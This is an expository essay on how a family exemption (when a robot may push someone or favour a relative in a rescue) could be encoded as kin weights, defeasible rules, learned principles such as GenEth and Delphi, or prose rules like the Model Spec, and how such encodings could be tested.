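When John had to choose between his cousin and a stranger, participants thought better of him for helping his cousin. All five studies found this preference in ordinary situations like John's. But the preference was modest, and someone who chose the stranger still scored above the midpoint of 5. The ratings are more consistent with a permission to help either person than with a strict duty to help the relative, at least when the stakes are as low as a few boxes and a sofa.

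The fifth study also included roles that require impartiality. In one scenario, two students email a professor for advice about graduate school, and one is her cousin's daughter. Participants judged the professor more favorably if she met with the student she didn't know. A kin weight therefore has to depend on the agent's current role, much as the condition `official` distinguishes a judge in court from the same judge on her way home.

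In those studies, participants rated a person's obligation and character at the same time, after learning what the person did, so a low opinion of someone could have affected their view of what he owed. *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations* (McManus, Mason and Young, 2021) pointed out this weakness and reported two new experiments in which 1,310 participants rated the obligation first. They thought people had a stronger obligation to help a sibling than a cousin, and a cousin than a stranger, even when the relatives had been out of touch for years.

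The second experiment also measured participants' assumptions about each relationship, such as how close the two people were and how often they had helped each other. These assumptions correlated more strongly with differences in perceived obligation than genetic relatedness did. A weight based only on a family tree would leave out much of what people seem to respond to.

The size of the effect also seems to vary between countries. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked 301 people in China and 273 in the United States to judge wrongs committed by parents, bosses, colleagues or salespeople. The Chinese participants were more lenient than the Americans toward parents and stricter toward everyone else. The stories involved insults, unfairness and disloyalty, not rescues, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a kin weight fitted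 to American answers would suit a machine sold in China.

People's stated sense of family duty may not predict how much they give up for their families. *Neural representations of the value of helping the family during adolescence* reports that adolescents in its sample gave more to family than to friends or strangers when giving was costly, but that those with a stronger sense of family obligation did not give more to family.

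### The brother on the trolley track

The number 30 comes from a model of how people judge someone who sacrifices strangers to save his brother. For *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues told 100 online participants about Hank, who throws a switch that diverts a trolley from the main track to a side track. In 11 layouts, each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he seemed to value all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

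Participants were more accepting when Hank saved more people and killed fewer. When the number of people saved was the same, they were less accepting if he killed his brother than if he killed a stranger. They were also less accepting of Hank saving his brother the more strangers died in his brother's place.

The model explains these answers by how an observer works out what Hank was trying to do:

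1. The observer considers many possible Hanks. Most want everyone to live, and a few want people dead. There is a 55 percent chance that Hank follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers.
2. For each possible Hank, the observer works out whether he would throw the switch, and discards those who would not.
3. For each remaining Hank, the observer asks which outcomes he intended. An outcome is intended if removing it from his decision would have changed his choice.
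4. The observer combines the probability that Hank intended harm with the number of lives saved and lost.

Suppose Hank lets two strangers die to save one person. If he saved a third stranger, his choice is hard to explain unless he made a mistake or wanted the two dead. If he saved his brother, an observer can explain the choice by Hank's love for him, and is therefore less likely to conclude that Hank meant to kill anyone.

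Let *x* be the probability that Hank did not intend harm, and *d* the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The probability that the observer finds the act permissible is

0.8 × 1/(1 + *e*^(−7(*x* − 0.7))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.3*d*))

The first term, about intentions, has four times the weight of the second, about lives. In both versions of the example, *d* is 1 − 2 = −1. Suppose, for illustration, that the observer sees a 10 percent chance that Hank intended harm when he saved his brother, and a 40 percent chance when he saved a stranger. The formula then gives 0.73 for the brother and 0.35 for the stranger.

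The brother counts as one life in *d*, like anyone else. The 30 is used only in the first step, where it describes what observers assume Hank cares about. It does not mean that he may sacrifice up to 30 strangers. If it did, one, two and five deaths would all be well within the limit, yet participants became less accepting as the number of deaths rose.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' average answers. The researchers chose the model's settings using those same answers, so this close fit doesn't show how well the model would predict new ones. A simpler version with three adjustable settings instead of five reached 0.95. No layout set the brother against more than five strangers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a choice between one brother and 29 strangers.

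### Adding up relationships

A single kin weight treats everyone as either a relative or a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed a formula that builds a person's weight out of several relationships. The weight that agent A places on person B is

*α*(A,B) = *φ*(A,B) + Σ *w*ₚ × *f*ₚ(A,B)

Each *p* is a type of relationship, such as kinship. The function *f*ₚ is 1 if A and B have that relationship and 0 if they don't, and *w*ₚ is how much A cares about that type of relationship. The sum runs over all the types. The term *φ* covers anything else that affects how A values B, such as a personal attachment.

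The model has six types: oneself, kin, members of the same group, people with whom one exchanges help, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone. Suppose Ivy's values for *w* are 0.30 for herself, 0.50 for kin, 0.08 for her group, 0.10 for people with whom she exchanges help, 0 for the wider community and 0.02 for everyone. These add up to 1, as the model requires. If *φ* is 0, her weights for four people are:

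| Person | Calculation | Weight | Compared with Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, her brother | 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.50 | 0.60 | 30 times |
| A friend from her group | 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 times |
| A stranger from her group | 0.02 + 0.08 | 0.10 | 5 times |
| Omar, a stranger from outside it | 0.02 | 0.02 | — |

The 30-to-1 ratio between Ben's weight and Omar's follows from Ivy's other values rather than from a choice she made, and it is very sensitive to the smallest of those values. If she cared slightly more about everyone (0.04 instead of 0.02) and slightly less about herself (0.28 instead of 0.30), Ben would count for 0.62 and Omar for 0.04. The ratio would fall to 15.5, even though her concern for kin would be unchanged.

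The group term is more troubling because it can cover gender, ethnicity, nationality and religion. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give these examples because they want to describe the values people actually hold. They note that some societies regard favoring kin as corruption and others as an obligation. A rule-writer has to decide which of these values a machine should have, and can set the group term to zero. A machine that kept Ivy's weights would save a stranger of her own religion over as many as four others.

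Similarly, when a role requires impartiality, the program has to switch off every term that favors particular people. If Ivy is on duty as a firefighter, setting only the kin term to zero would still leave Ben with a weight of 0.10 and Omar with 0.02, because Ben belongs to her group.

The formula also assumes that relationships work the same in both directions. If Ivy is Ben's kin, Ben is Ivy's kin. To give a father a stronger duty toward his small daughter than she has toward him, the writer must give each of them a different value of *w* or add a type of relationship such as `in_care_of`.

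The model multiplies an act's effect on each person's welfare by that person's weight, then adds up the results. Acts with higher totals are more likely to be chosen. If a life is worth 10 and randomness is set to a middling level, Ivy would save Ben instead of Omar in Case 6 about 98 percent of the time. The remaining 2 percent represents human inconsistency rather than permission to save Omar, and there is no reason to build that inconsistency into a rescue robot.

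### Why the weight cancels in a rescue

A kin weight cannot explain the exemption that the father and daughter seem to illustrate. Let *k* be the kin weight, which is 1 for a stranger. As before, a push causes harm *h* and has probability *p* of preventing a greater harm *H*. If the same person suffers the harm and gets the benefit, the push is worth making when

*k* × *pH* − *k* × *h* > 0

The weight *k* multiplies both sides of the inequality, so it cancels and does not affect the verdict. This leaves *pH* > *h*, the same threshold as for pushing anyone else.

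In the HERA examples, a life has a value of 10 and a bruise has a value of 1. With a kin weight of 30, the father's push in Case 3 scores 30 × 10 − 30 × 1 = 270. The push that saves a stranger in Case 4 scores 10 − 1 = 9. Both scores are positive, so the program permits both pushes. No positive kin weight, however large, would make the program permit the first and forbid the second.

The weight also makes a pointless shove worse when the victim is a relative. The shove scores −1 in Case 1 and −30 in Case 2, where the victim is a relative. This agrees with research cited by McManus and colleagues, in which people condemned the abuse of family members more than the abuse of friends or coworkers.

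The cancellation fails if the program includes a penalty that the weight doesn't multiply. Suppose a programmer wants to discourage pushing and subtracts 20 points from every push. Case 3 still passes, with 270 − 20 = 250, but Case 4 fails, with 9 − 20 = −11. The program now lets people rescue relatives and forbids them to rescue strangers, just like the two-line program for the family exemption, although no line of code contains that rule.

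A fixed reluctance to kill could also explain why participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than one stranger to save five strangers. Killing one person to save five produces a gain of 5*k* − *k* = 4*k*, which is 4 for strangers (*k* = 1) and 120 for brothers if *k* is 30. If people need a gain of, say, 50 before they are willing to kill, they would do so only in the brothers' case. Kurzban and colleagues conclude that theories of altruism, including those based on kinship, don't explain why moral judgment follows rules.

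Leaving a risk to the agent unmultiplied is more reasonable. Suppose the push is certain to kill the agent, whose own life also counts as 10. For a stranger, the total is 9 − 10 = −1, so the program instructs the agent to hold back. For a daughter, it is 270 − 10 = 260, so the program instructs the father to go ahead. A writer who thinks this sacrifice should be optional would need to add a separate permission to hold back.

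### Twenty-nine strangers

The weight stops canceling when one person suffers the harm and another gets the benefit. If the agent saves one relative and *n* strangers die, the act scores

10*k* − 10*n*

The score is positive whenever the number of strangers, *n*, is less than the kin weight, *k*. With a kin weight of 30, the program will let up to 29 strangers die to save one relative, and at 30 the score is zero. If each stranger would only break a leg, the limit is 49 strangers, because 49 × 6 = 294, which is less than 300.

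The calculation is the same whether the strangers are human shields (Case 5a), bystanders the agent knocks aside (Case 5b) or people left in the road (Case 6). Kagan found this flaw in Scheffler's multiplier.

A smaller weight would reduce the number of deaths but wouldn't fix the problem. To stop the program from killing even one stranger to save one relative in Case 5, the writer would have to reduce *k* to 1, and the relative would then no longer have the priority that breaks the tie in Case 6.

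The experiments confirm that weights alone don't describe how people choose. If only welfare mattered, someone who refuses to divert a trolley from five strangers toward his brother would have to value the brother at more than five strangers. Someone who refuses to push one stranger to save five brothers would have to value each brother at less than a fifth of a stranger. Both refusals are common, at 66 percent for close relatives on the side track and 44 percent on the footbridge, but no single kin weight fits both. A kin weight also can't explain why 23 percent of people at the farmer's market refused to sacrifice one stranger for five. These people seem to object to killing as such, which a program needs a separate constraint to represent.

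### Three constraints on the weight

One option is to cap the harm the agent may do to any one bystander. With a cap of 1, the agent may bruise a stranger to reach his relative but may not break the stranger's leg. The cap must apply only to harm the agent does. If it also covered harm he fails to prevent, he would not be allowed to save anyone in Case 6, because whoever he left behind would lose 10.

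A cap limits how much each person is harmed, but not how the harm comes about or how many people are harmed. It would let the agent use a stranger as a shield if the stranger suffered only a bruise. With a kin weight of 30, it would also let the agent bruise 299 bystanders to save one relative.

A ban on harm as a means, taken from the doctrine of double effect, has the opposite strengths. It rules out the human shield even if the injury is only a bruise. But it allows serious harm as a side effect, and the amount allowed then depends on the weight. An agent would be permitted to kill 29 bystanders by knocking them into traffic on the way to his relative.

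The strictest option is to rank the considerations. The program first compares how much harm each act would do to bystanders, and looks at the weighted totals only if the acts tie, so no kin weight can outweigh an injury. This protects bystanders completely but, like R5, it also forbids the bruise in Case 5b. If the writer ranks only serious harm first, the program still has to deal with small risks, because any shove has some tiny chance of cracking a skull. Under a strict ranking, a one-in-a-million risk to a bystander would outweigh the certain death of the relative. The program would need to ignore risks below some minimum probability, and the ranking would then no longer be strict.

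With a kin weight of 30, the constraints give these verdicts on acts that save a relative:

| Constraint | Shield, bruise | Shield, broken leg | Knocked aside, bruise | Knocked aside, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Cap of 1 on harm done to a bystander | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Ban on harm as a means | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
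| Strict ranking of all harm to bystanders | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cap and ban together | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

The cap and the ban work best together, because each covers what the other misses. A program can apply them before it looks at any weights:

1. Discard every act that uses harm to a bystander as a means.
2. Discard every act that does more than the permitted harm to any bystander.
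3. Choose the remaining act with the highest weighted total.

Doing nothing always passes the first two steps, so the program always has at least one option. In Case 6, neither rescue harms a bystander, so both pass and the kin weight decides between them. With that weight, the program would also save one relative over 29 strangers. A writer who finds that excessive can choose a smaller weight. A weight of 1.5 would put a relative ahead of one stranger but not two.

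Someone who agrees with Lazar that a father may do more harm than a passer-by can set the cap in the second step at 6 for people saving a relative and 1 for everyone else. The father could then break a bystander's leg to reach his daughter, but could not kill the bystander. The cap shows directly how much harm kinship can justify, whereas someone reading the program would have to work that out from a kin weight of 30.

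## Learning the exemption from examples or stating it in plain language

To write a rule with priorities or a formula with a kin weight, the writer must know what the exemption is. Most people find it easier to judge a particular push than to state the principle behind their judgment. The writer can therefore collect such judgments for a program to learn from, or describe the exemption in ordinary prose for a language model to apply.

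### How GenEth learns a principle

Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth, a program that infers a moral principle from cases an ethicist has already judged. Each case is a choice between two actions. The ethicist decides which action is better and scores both on several duties, using a positive whole number if the action satisfies the duty and a negative one if it violates the duty. GenEth then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's.

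A principle has one or more clauses, each setting a minimum difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause.

In the main example, a car's automated system must decide whether to take over from the driver. The driver swerves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judges that the system should leave him in control. Both options score the same on preventing a collision and staying in lane, but leaving him in control scores 1 on respecting his autonomy and taking over scores −1. The differences are therefore (0, 0, 2). GenEth also creates a counterexample by swapping the two actions, which gives (0, 0, −2).

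GenEth starts with a single clause whose minimums are as low as possible, (−2, −2, −2). The example and the counterexample both meet them, so GenEth raises the minimum for autonomy to −1, which only the example meets. In the next case, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane and the system should take over. The differences are (0, 2, −2). This example falls below the autonomy minimum, so GenEth adds a second clause for actions that do better on staying in lane. It also raises the lane minimum in the first clause, because the new counterexample would otherwise satisfy that clause. This way of learning logical rules from examples and counterexamples is called inductive logic programming.

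### Scoring the six cases

To apply GenEth to pushing, suppose the ethicist uses four duties and scores from −2 to 2:

- `protect`: prevent serious harm
- `no_injury`: avoid injuring anyone
- `no_shield`: avoid using anyone as a shield
- `family`: look after relatives

In Case 3, the father's push might score (2, −1, 0, 2) and holding back (−2, 1, 0, −2), so the differences are (4, −2, 0, 4). With similar scores for the other cases, the ethicist's judgments might look like this:

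| Case | Better action | `protect` | `no_injury` | `no_shield` | `family` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stranger, no danger | Hold back | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: relative, no danger | Hold back | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3: relative, pushed clear | Push | 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4: stranger, pushed clear | Push | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5a: stranger as a shield, broken leg | Hold back | −4 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 5b: stranger knocked aside, bruise | Push | 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
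| 6: only one can be saved | Save the relative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Here is one principle that fits all seven judgments. Each name stands for the score of action X minus the score of action Y.

```
prefer X to Y if  no_shield ≥ 1
              or  protect ≥ 1    and no_shield ≥ -1
              or  no_injury ≥ 1  and protect ≥ -3
              or  family ≥ 1     and no_shield ≥ -1
```

The first line rules out human shields. The second favors rescues, the third forbids pointless shoves, and the last breaks the tie in Case 6.

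Unfortunately, another principle fits just as well. Replace `no_shield ≥ 1` with `no_injury ≥ 3`, and `no_shield ≥ -1` with `no_injury ≥ -3`, and every verdict in the table stays the same. The stranger in Case 5a is the only person who serves as a shield and also the only one who breaks a leg, so the examples don't show which of these facts makes the act wrong. The two principles disagree about cases that separate them:

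| New case | Principle about shields | Principle about injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger as a shield, bruise | Hold back | Use the shield |
| Stranger knocked aside, broken leg | Push | Hold back |

If the ethicist judges both acts wrong and adds them as examples, GenEth has to keep both conditions. The result resembles the combination that worked best with kin weights, which was a cap on harm and a ban on harm as a means.

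A poor choice of examples can also recreate the original mistake about family. Suppose the ethicist enters only Case 1 and Case 3, the stranger in no danger and the daughter in front of the car. The following principle fits both:

```
prefer X to Y if  family ≥ 1
              or  no_injury ≥ 1  and family ≥ -3
```

In Case 4, the principle would have the agent leave the stranger in the road, as the two-line program did. Adding Case 4 to the examples corrects this, because the principle then no longer fits every judgment. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) reports that an earlier program needed only four training cases to learn a principle covering all 18 possible cases of a medical dilemma. A small set of examples can be enough if someone chooses them well.

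GenEth does help an ethicist notice missing duties. Cases 3 and 5b have identical scores, although the daughter benefits from being bruised and the stranger doesn't. If the ethicist judged the shove in Case 5b to be wrong, GenEth would detect a contradiction, because two cases with the same scores can't have opposite verdicts. The ethicist would then have to add a duty, such as not harming people who get nothing in return, or use a wider range of scores.

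Permissions are harder to represent because every example has to identify one action as better. An ethicist who thinks the agent in Case 6 may save either person can't enter that judgment. Leaving out the case would avoid teaching GenEth a duty to save the relative, but the principle it learns might still imply one.

### Can ethicists' judgments support a rule?

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) compared GenEth's principles with the judgments of five ethicists on 28 questions in four areas, including search and rescue. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent. However, 60 percent of the questions came from the cases used for training, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. On every question, a majority agreed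 with the program.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to using ethicists' opinions as training data. (This is John Hooker, not the Brad Hooker discussed earlier.) They cite research suggesting that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as anyone else's. They also argue that nobody can derive what people ought to do from what people think. A program that learns from biased judgments will reproduce the bias, and checking those judgments requires a principle that doesn't come from the same data.

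Disagreement among ethicists is another difficulty. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reply that a machine may be unable to avoid the decision, since not choosing is itself a choice. In Case 6, for example, a robot that does nothing because ethicists disagree lets both people die.

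Hooker and Kim also doubt that scores can protect an individual from a large group. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please the media and raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders benefit by one point each, they argue, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a program that added up its scores, as the kin-weight formula does, but GenEth's clauses don't add scores. The clause `no_shield ≥ 1` rules out a human shield however many people the shield would save.

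Kim and colleagues propose testing an agent's reasons instead. An action plan is an act plus the conditions under which the agent considers it justified. One of their tests, respect for autonomy, is whether the agent's plan conflicts with another person's ethical plan. Two plans are compatible if the acts can happen together or their conditions can't both be true.

They apply this test to someone pulled out of the path of a car:

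- **The pedestrian's plan:** if I want to catch the bus, the stop is across the street and *no car is coming*, I will cross.
- **The rescuer's plan:** if *a car is coming* and the pedestrian is about to cross, I will stop her.

The rescuer stops her from crossing, but she never planned to cross in front of a car, so their plans don't conflict and pulling her back respects her autonomy. The test gives the same result for a sister and a stranger.

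It also offers a way to tell whether kinship belongs in the rule. Hooker and Kim require a plan to state the agent's reasons as generally as possible. Their example is an ambulance driver who turns on the siren because he is late to meet his boss. If he would also use it when late to pick up his children, his real reason is that he wants to be on time. Similarly, if the father in Case 3 would also push a stranger clear, he doesn't need "she is my daughter" to justify the push.

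The test is less helpful in Case 5b. The stranger planned to walk along the sidewalk, and that plan doesn't allow for someone shoving him aside. Kim and colleagues accept coercion when there is implied consent, so the shove might pass if people who use a sidewalk implicitly agree to make way in an emergency. But people consult their intuitions to answer that kind of question. The objection to GenEth is therefore strongest where judgments differ, and the alternative doesn't avoid intuition there either. In Cases 1 to 4, where almost everyone agrees, a rule-writer can reasonably rely on ethicists' judgments.

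A writer can also combine learning with handwritten rules. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, a 2019 proposal for an ethical chatbot, does this because experts can't write intermediate rules for every situation in advance. In a rule about pushing, a writer could state the ban on human shields directly and let the program learn from examples which injuries count as minor.

### Delphi and the judgments of crowds

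Researchers have also trained programs on far more judgments than an ethicist could score. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, introduced Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of an act and replies with a judgment such as "it's rude". They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by online workers. Some of its answers depend on relationships:

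| Act | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a phone call from your parents | It is rude |
| Ignoring a phone call from your parents who abandoned you | It's okay |
| Ignoring a phone call from a friend | It's rude |
| Ignoring a phone call from a friend with whom you just had a fight | It's reasonable |

These answers fit the philosophical view that the quality of a relationship matters more than shared blood. Delphi's answers also changed with an act's purpose. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

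However, Delphi had no equivalent of `relative(B,A)`. The relationship appeared only in the user's description, which had to mention it and make clear whose relative the person was. For example, "pushing a brother" could mean pushing the user's own brother or pushing a monk.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi matched the workers' judgments on 92.8 percent of new examples. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched 79.5 percent without seeing any examples. When the researchers trained Delphi on only 0.1 percent of the training data, at most 1,700 judgments, its accuracy was still 86.9 percent. A writer might therefore not need millions of judgments to teach a model about pushing, particularly if the examples differ in the facts that matter.

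An accuracy of 92.8 percent means about one mistake in every 14 answers, which is too many for a machine that can break someone's leg. The score also measures agreement with the workers, most of whom were educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi picked up widespread biases and had limited awareness of other cultures. Its verdict on favoring a relative would only predict what such workers would say, and they could be wrong.

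Delphi had particular trouble with exceptions. Its developers reported that it struggled with potentially unlawful acts, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Being in a hurry doesn't justify running a red light, but an emergency might, and people may excuse someone who steals to feed hungry children. A family exemption also depends on telling good reasons from bad ones.

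Delphi's limits were also hard to find. An article from the Carnegie Council reports that Delphi considered it "reasonable" to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children, "okay" to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and "wasteful" to spend $15 billion. The answer changed somewhere between $15 million and $15 billion, but no line of code contains the limit. If Delphi permitted a bruise and forbade a broken leg, a rule-writer would have to find the boundary by asking about one injury after another. With GenEth, the rule-writer could read the boundary in a clause and look up the examples behind it.

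*NormBank* (2023) stores more of the context separately, using a scheme called SCENE to organize the circumstances a social norm depends on, such as the setting and people's roles. The norms are defeasible, so adding a circumstance can change the verdict. An entry on pushing could record that the setting is a street, the agent's role is "brother" and the other person is in front of a car. A writer could change "brother" to "stranger" and compare the verdicts, as with Cases 3 and 4. Human evaluators confirmed that models trained on NormBank could make new inferences of this kind. The researchers had no data on how quickly its norms would go out of date.

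MoralExceptQA, the test set in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), measures whether language models can predict when people will allow someone to break a rule. This is closer to a rule-writer's problem than a general collection of moral judgments is, because a model can judge most everyday acts well and still fail whenever a rule has an exception.

All three projects were done when researchers had good reason to train a special model for moral judgment. General-purpose language models have become far more capable since GPT-4, and a writer who wants one to handle exceptions flexibly can now explain them in prose.

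### Writing the exemption in prose

A prose version of the exemption might read:

> Do not push people. You may push someone to spare that person a clearly greater harm if a warning would not be enough, whether or not the person is related to your user. You may knock a bystander aside to save a life if you expect to cause no more than a bruise. Never use anyone as a shield. If you can save only one of two people, and one is your user's relative, save the relative.

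These five sentences cover all six cases, and anyone can read them. They may also help in situations the writer didn't foresee. If a father pushes his daughter out of danger and she knocks a cyclist off his bike, the defeasible rules for pushing produce no verdict. A language model could compare the cyclist to the bystander in the third sentence, take into account that the father didn't push the cyclist and may not have seen him, and reach a sensible conclusion without a new rule.

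The drawback of plain language is that the writer can't work out the model's verdict from the text. Two models could read "clearly greater harm" differently, and so could one model given two descriptions of the same scene. A model might also count a fiancé as a "relative" in one conversation but not in the next. Defining the terms can reduce this variation, but more detailed definitions make the prose more like the code it was supposed to replace.

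### What developers leave to judgment

AI companies already use long prose documents to describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its own, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't address a situation. The new version is organized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care.

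Several of these values bear on how far a model may favor its user's relatives, though none is specifically about family. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness as helping people pursue what matters to them, which for most users would include their children's safety. Harm minimization requires respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Care means attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social norms.

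In Case 5a, harm minimization and care both weigh heavily against dragging a stranger in front of the user's daughter. In Case 6, faithfulness favors the daughter, and care is compatible with saving her if social norms let people put their own families first. The values don't determine how badly a bystander may be hurt in Case 5b, so a developer who wants a particular limit has to write it down.

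The Spec also has a chain of command that resolves conflicts between instructions, much as priorities do between defeasible rules. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers give instructions within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can explicitly override some principles but not those at the highest level, called root. A writer who borrows this structure should put the ban on human shields at the root level, or a frightened parent could cancel it. The preference for relatives in Case 6 can go at a lower level, because users should be able to ask the robot to save whoever is closest.

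OpenAI has reasons not to leave such decisions entirely to the model. Its earlier explanation of the Spec describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which its models should not pursue autonomously. They should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may help a user reconsider an angry email before sending it, but should not treat a prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

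That advice works for emails because there is time to ask. Pushing someone out of the road often relies on hypothetical consent, a prediction of what the person would agree to. A prose rule for pushing should therefore state that the model may act on this prediction when the danger is serious and there is no time for an answer. Otherwise, a model that applies the warning about predictions too broadly might wait for permission while the car approaches.

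Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. Someone who shares Bernard Williams's worry about "one thought too many" might prefer the emphasis on character, because a good person doesn't consult a rule before saving his wife. But the stranger's family in Case 6 will want to know why the machine left him in the road, and saying that it has a good character would do little to explain that.

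Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec applies to any exemption written in prose. He says many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Cases 1 and 5a would have the same weakness as examples. The shove in Case 1 helps nobody, and the act in Case 5a uses a stranger as a shield and also breaks his leg. Better examples would be a case where a stranger used as a shield gets only a bruise, and a case where a bystander breaks a leg when the agent knocks him aside. GenEth needed the same two cases.

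Even a well-written document doesn't guarantee the behavior it describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A prose rule can fail because the writer left something out, because the model misread it, or because training didn't make the model follow it reliably. Rewording the rule fixes only some of these failures.

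Another reason to word the instruction carefully is that, in the earlier test on reporting wrongdoing, six language models' answers about what is right differed from their predictions of what people do. Telling a model to "treat relatives the way people do" could therefore lead to different behavior than telling it to "treat relatives the way people should". The test involved no rescues, so it doesn't show whether either wording would lead a model to sacrifice a stranger.

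### Keeping a rule that people can inspect

A language model's flexibility is most useful for working out the facts. The model can infer that a woman wearing headphones won't hear a shout, or that a man lying in the road is a stunt performer, and no one could write a separate rule for every such situation. Flexibility is less useful for deciding whether a robot may use someone as a shield, because the rule's writer already knows the answer and wants it to be the same every time.

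A writer can take advantage of this difference by having the model answer a fixed list of questions and letting a short program determine the verdict:

| Question for the language model | Fact for the program |
|---|---|
| Would the push spare this person a clearly greater harm? | `saves_person_pushed` |
| Would a warning be enough? | `warning_enough` |
| Would the push save anyone? | `saves_someone` |
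| Would it harm anyone it doesn't save? | `harms_third_party` |
| Would that harm be minor and only a side effect? | `only_minor_side_harm` |

The program then applies the defeasible rules from earlier. If the robot wrongly pushes someone, an investigator can check whether the model got a fact wrong or the program had a bad rule. The list has no question about whether the person is a relative, because the answer affects none of these verdicts. The writer needs to add one only if both people in Case 6 are in danger and the writer wants the robot to put its user's family first.

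Kim and colleagues similarly use ethical principles to determine what has to be true for an act to be right, and machine learning to help establish whether it is true. Jiang and colleagues also recommend combining judgments learned from people with principles imposed from above, an approach they trace to John Rawls's view that ethical theory has to "work from both ends".

The verdict still depends on judgment, because "clearly greater" and "minor" are partly moral terms. The language model could justify a push by calling a broken leg minor. The writer can prevent this by asking the model for the likely injury and having the program decide whether it is minor. The writer also has to choose what happens when the rules give no verdict, as with the cyclist. Letting the language model decide keeps its flexibility for unforeseen cases, whereas telling the robot to hold back would leave the daughter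 in front of the car.

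## Testing an encoded exemption

The writer of an exemption can test it by giving it a case, changing one fact, and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. This works whether the exemption consists of rules, weights or prose. Software engineers call the method metamorphic testing, which *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes as checking whether an output stays the same, or changes predictably, after a controlled change to the input. It is useful when nobody has an answer key for every case.

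Testing cases one at a time can miss serious mistakes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for himself. People rated this morally good, at 2.56 on average. When the researchers changed the purchase to food for his children, the average fell to −0.32, but the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 3.7 to 3.81. Someone who tested only the first sentence would have concluded that the model roughly agreed with people.

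In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas so that a stranger became a family member, while the possible actions stayed the same. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers as people did when a relative was involved.

### Ten pairs and their verdicts

The six standard cases yield ten pairs, each differing in one fact:

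| Change | Pair | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap relative and stranger | Case 1 and Case 2 | No, both forbidden |
| | Case 3 and Case 4 | No, both permitted |
| | Bystander knocked aside and bruised, to save a relative or a stranger | No, both permitted |
| | Bystander used as a shield, with a broken leg, to save a relative or a stranger | No, both forbidden |
| Remove the danger | Case 3 and Case 2 | Yes, to forbidden |
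| | Case 4 and Case 1 | Yes, to forbidden |
| Add a gentler alternative | Case 3, and Case 3 when a shout would work | Yes, to forbidden |
| | Case 4, and Case 4 when a shout would work | Yes, to forbidden |
| Turn the side effect into a means | Bystander bruised by being knocked aside, or bruised as a shield | Yes, to forbidden |
| Make kinship unknown | Case 3, and Case 3 with no family record | No, both permitted |

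Cases 5a and 5b are not a pair, because their injuries differ.

Some verdicts are too controversial to score. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may break a bystander's leg, or kill him, by knocking him aside to save a relative. They also disagree about whether the agent in Case 6 may save the stranger or must save his relative. The tester should mark these cases as disputed and record what the program does without counting it as right or wrong.

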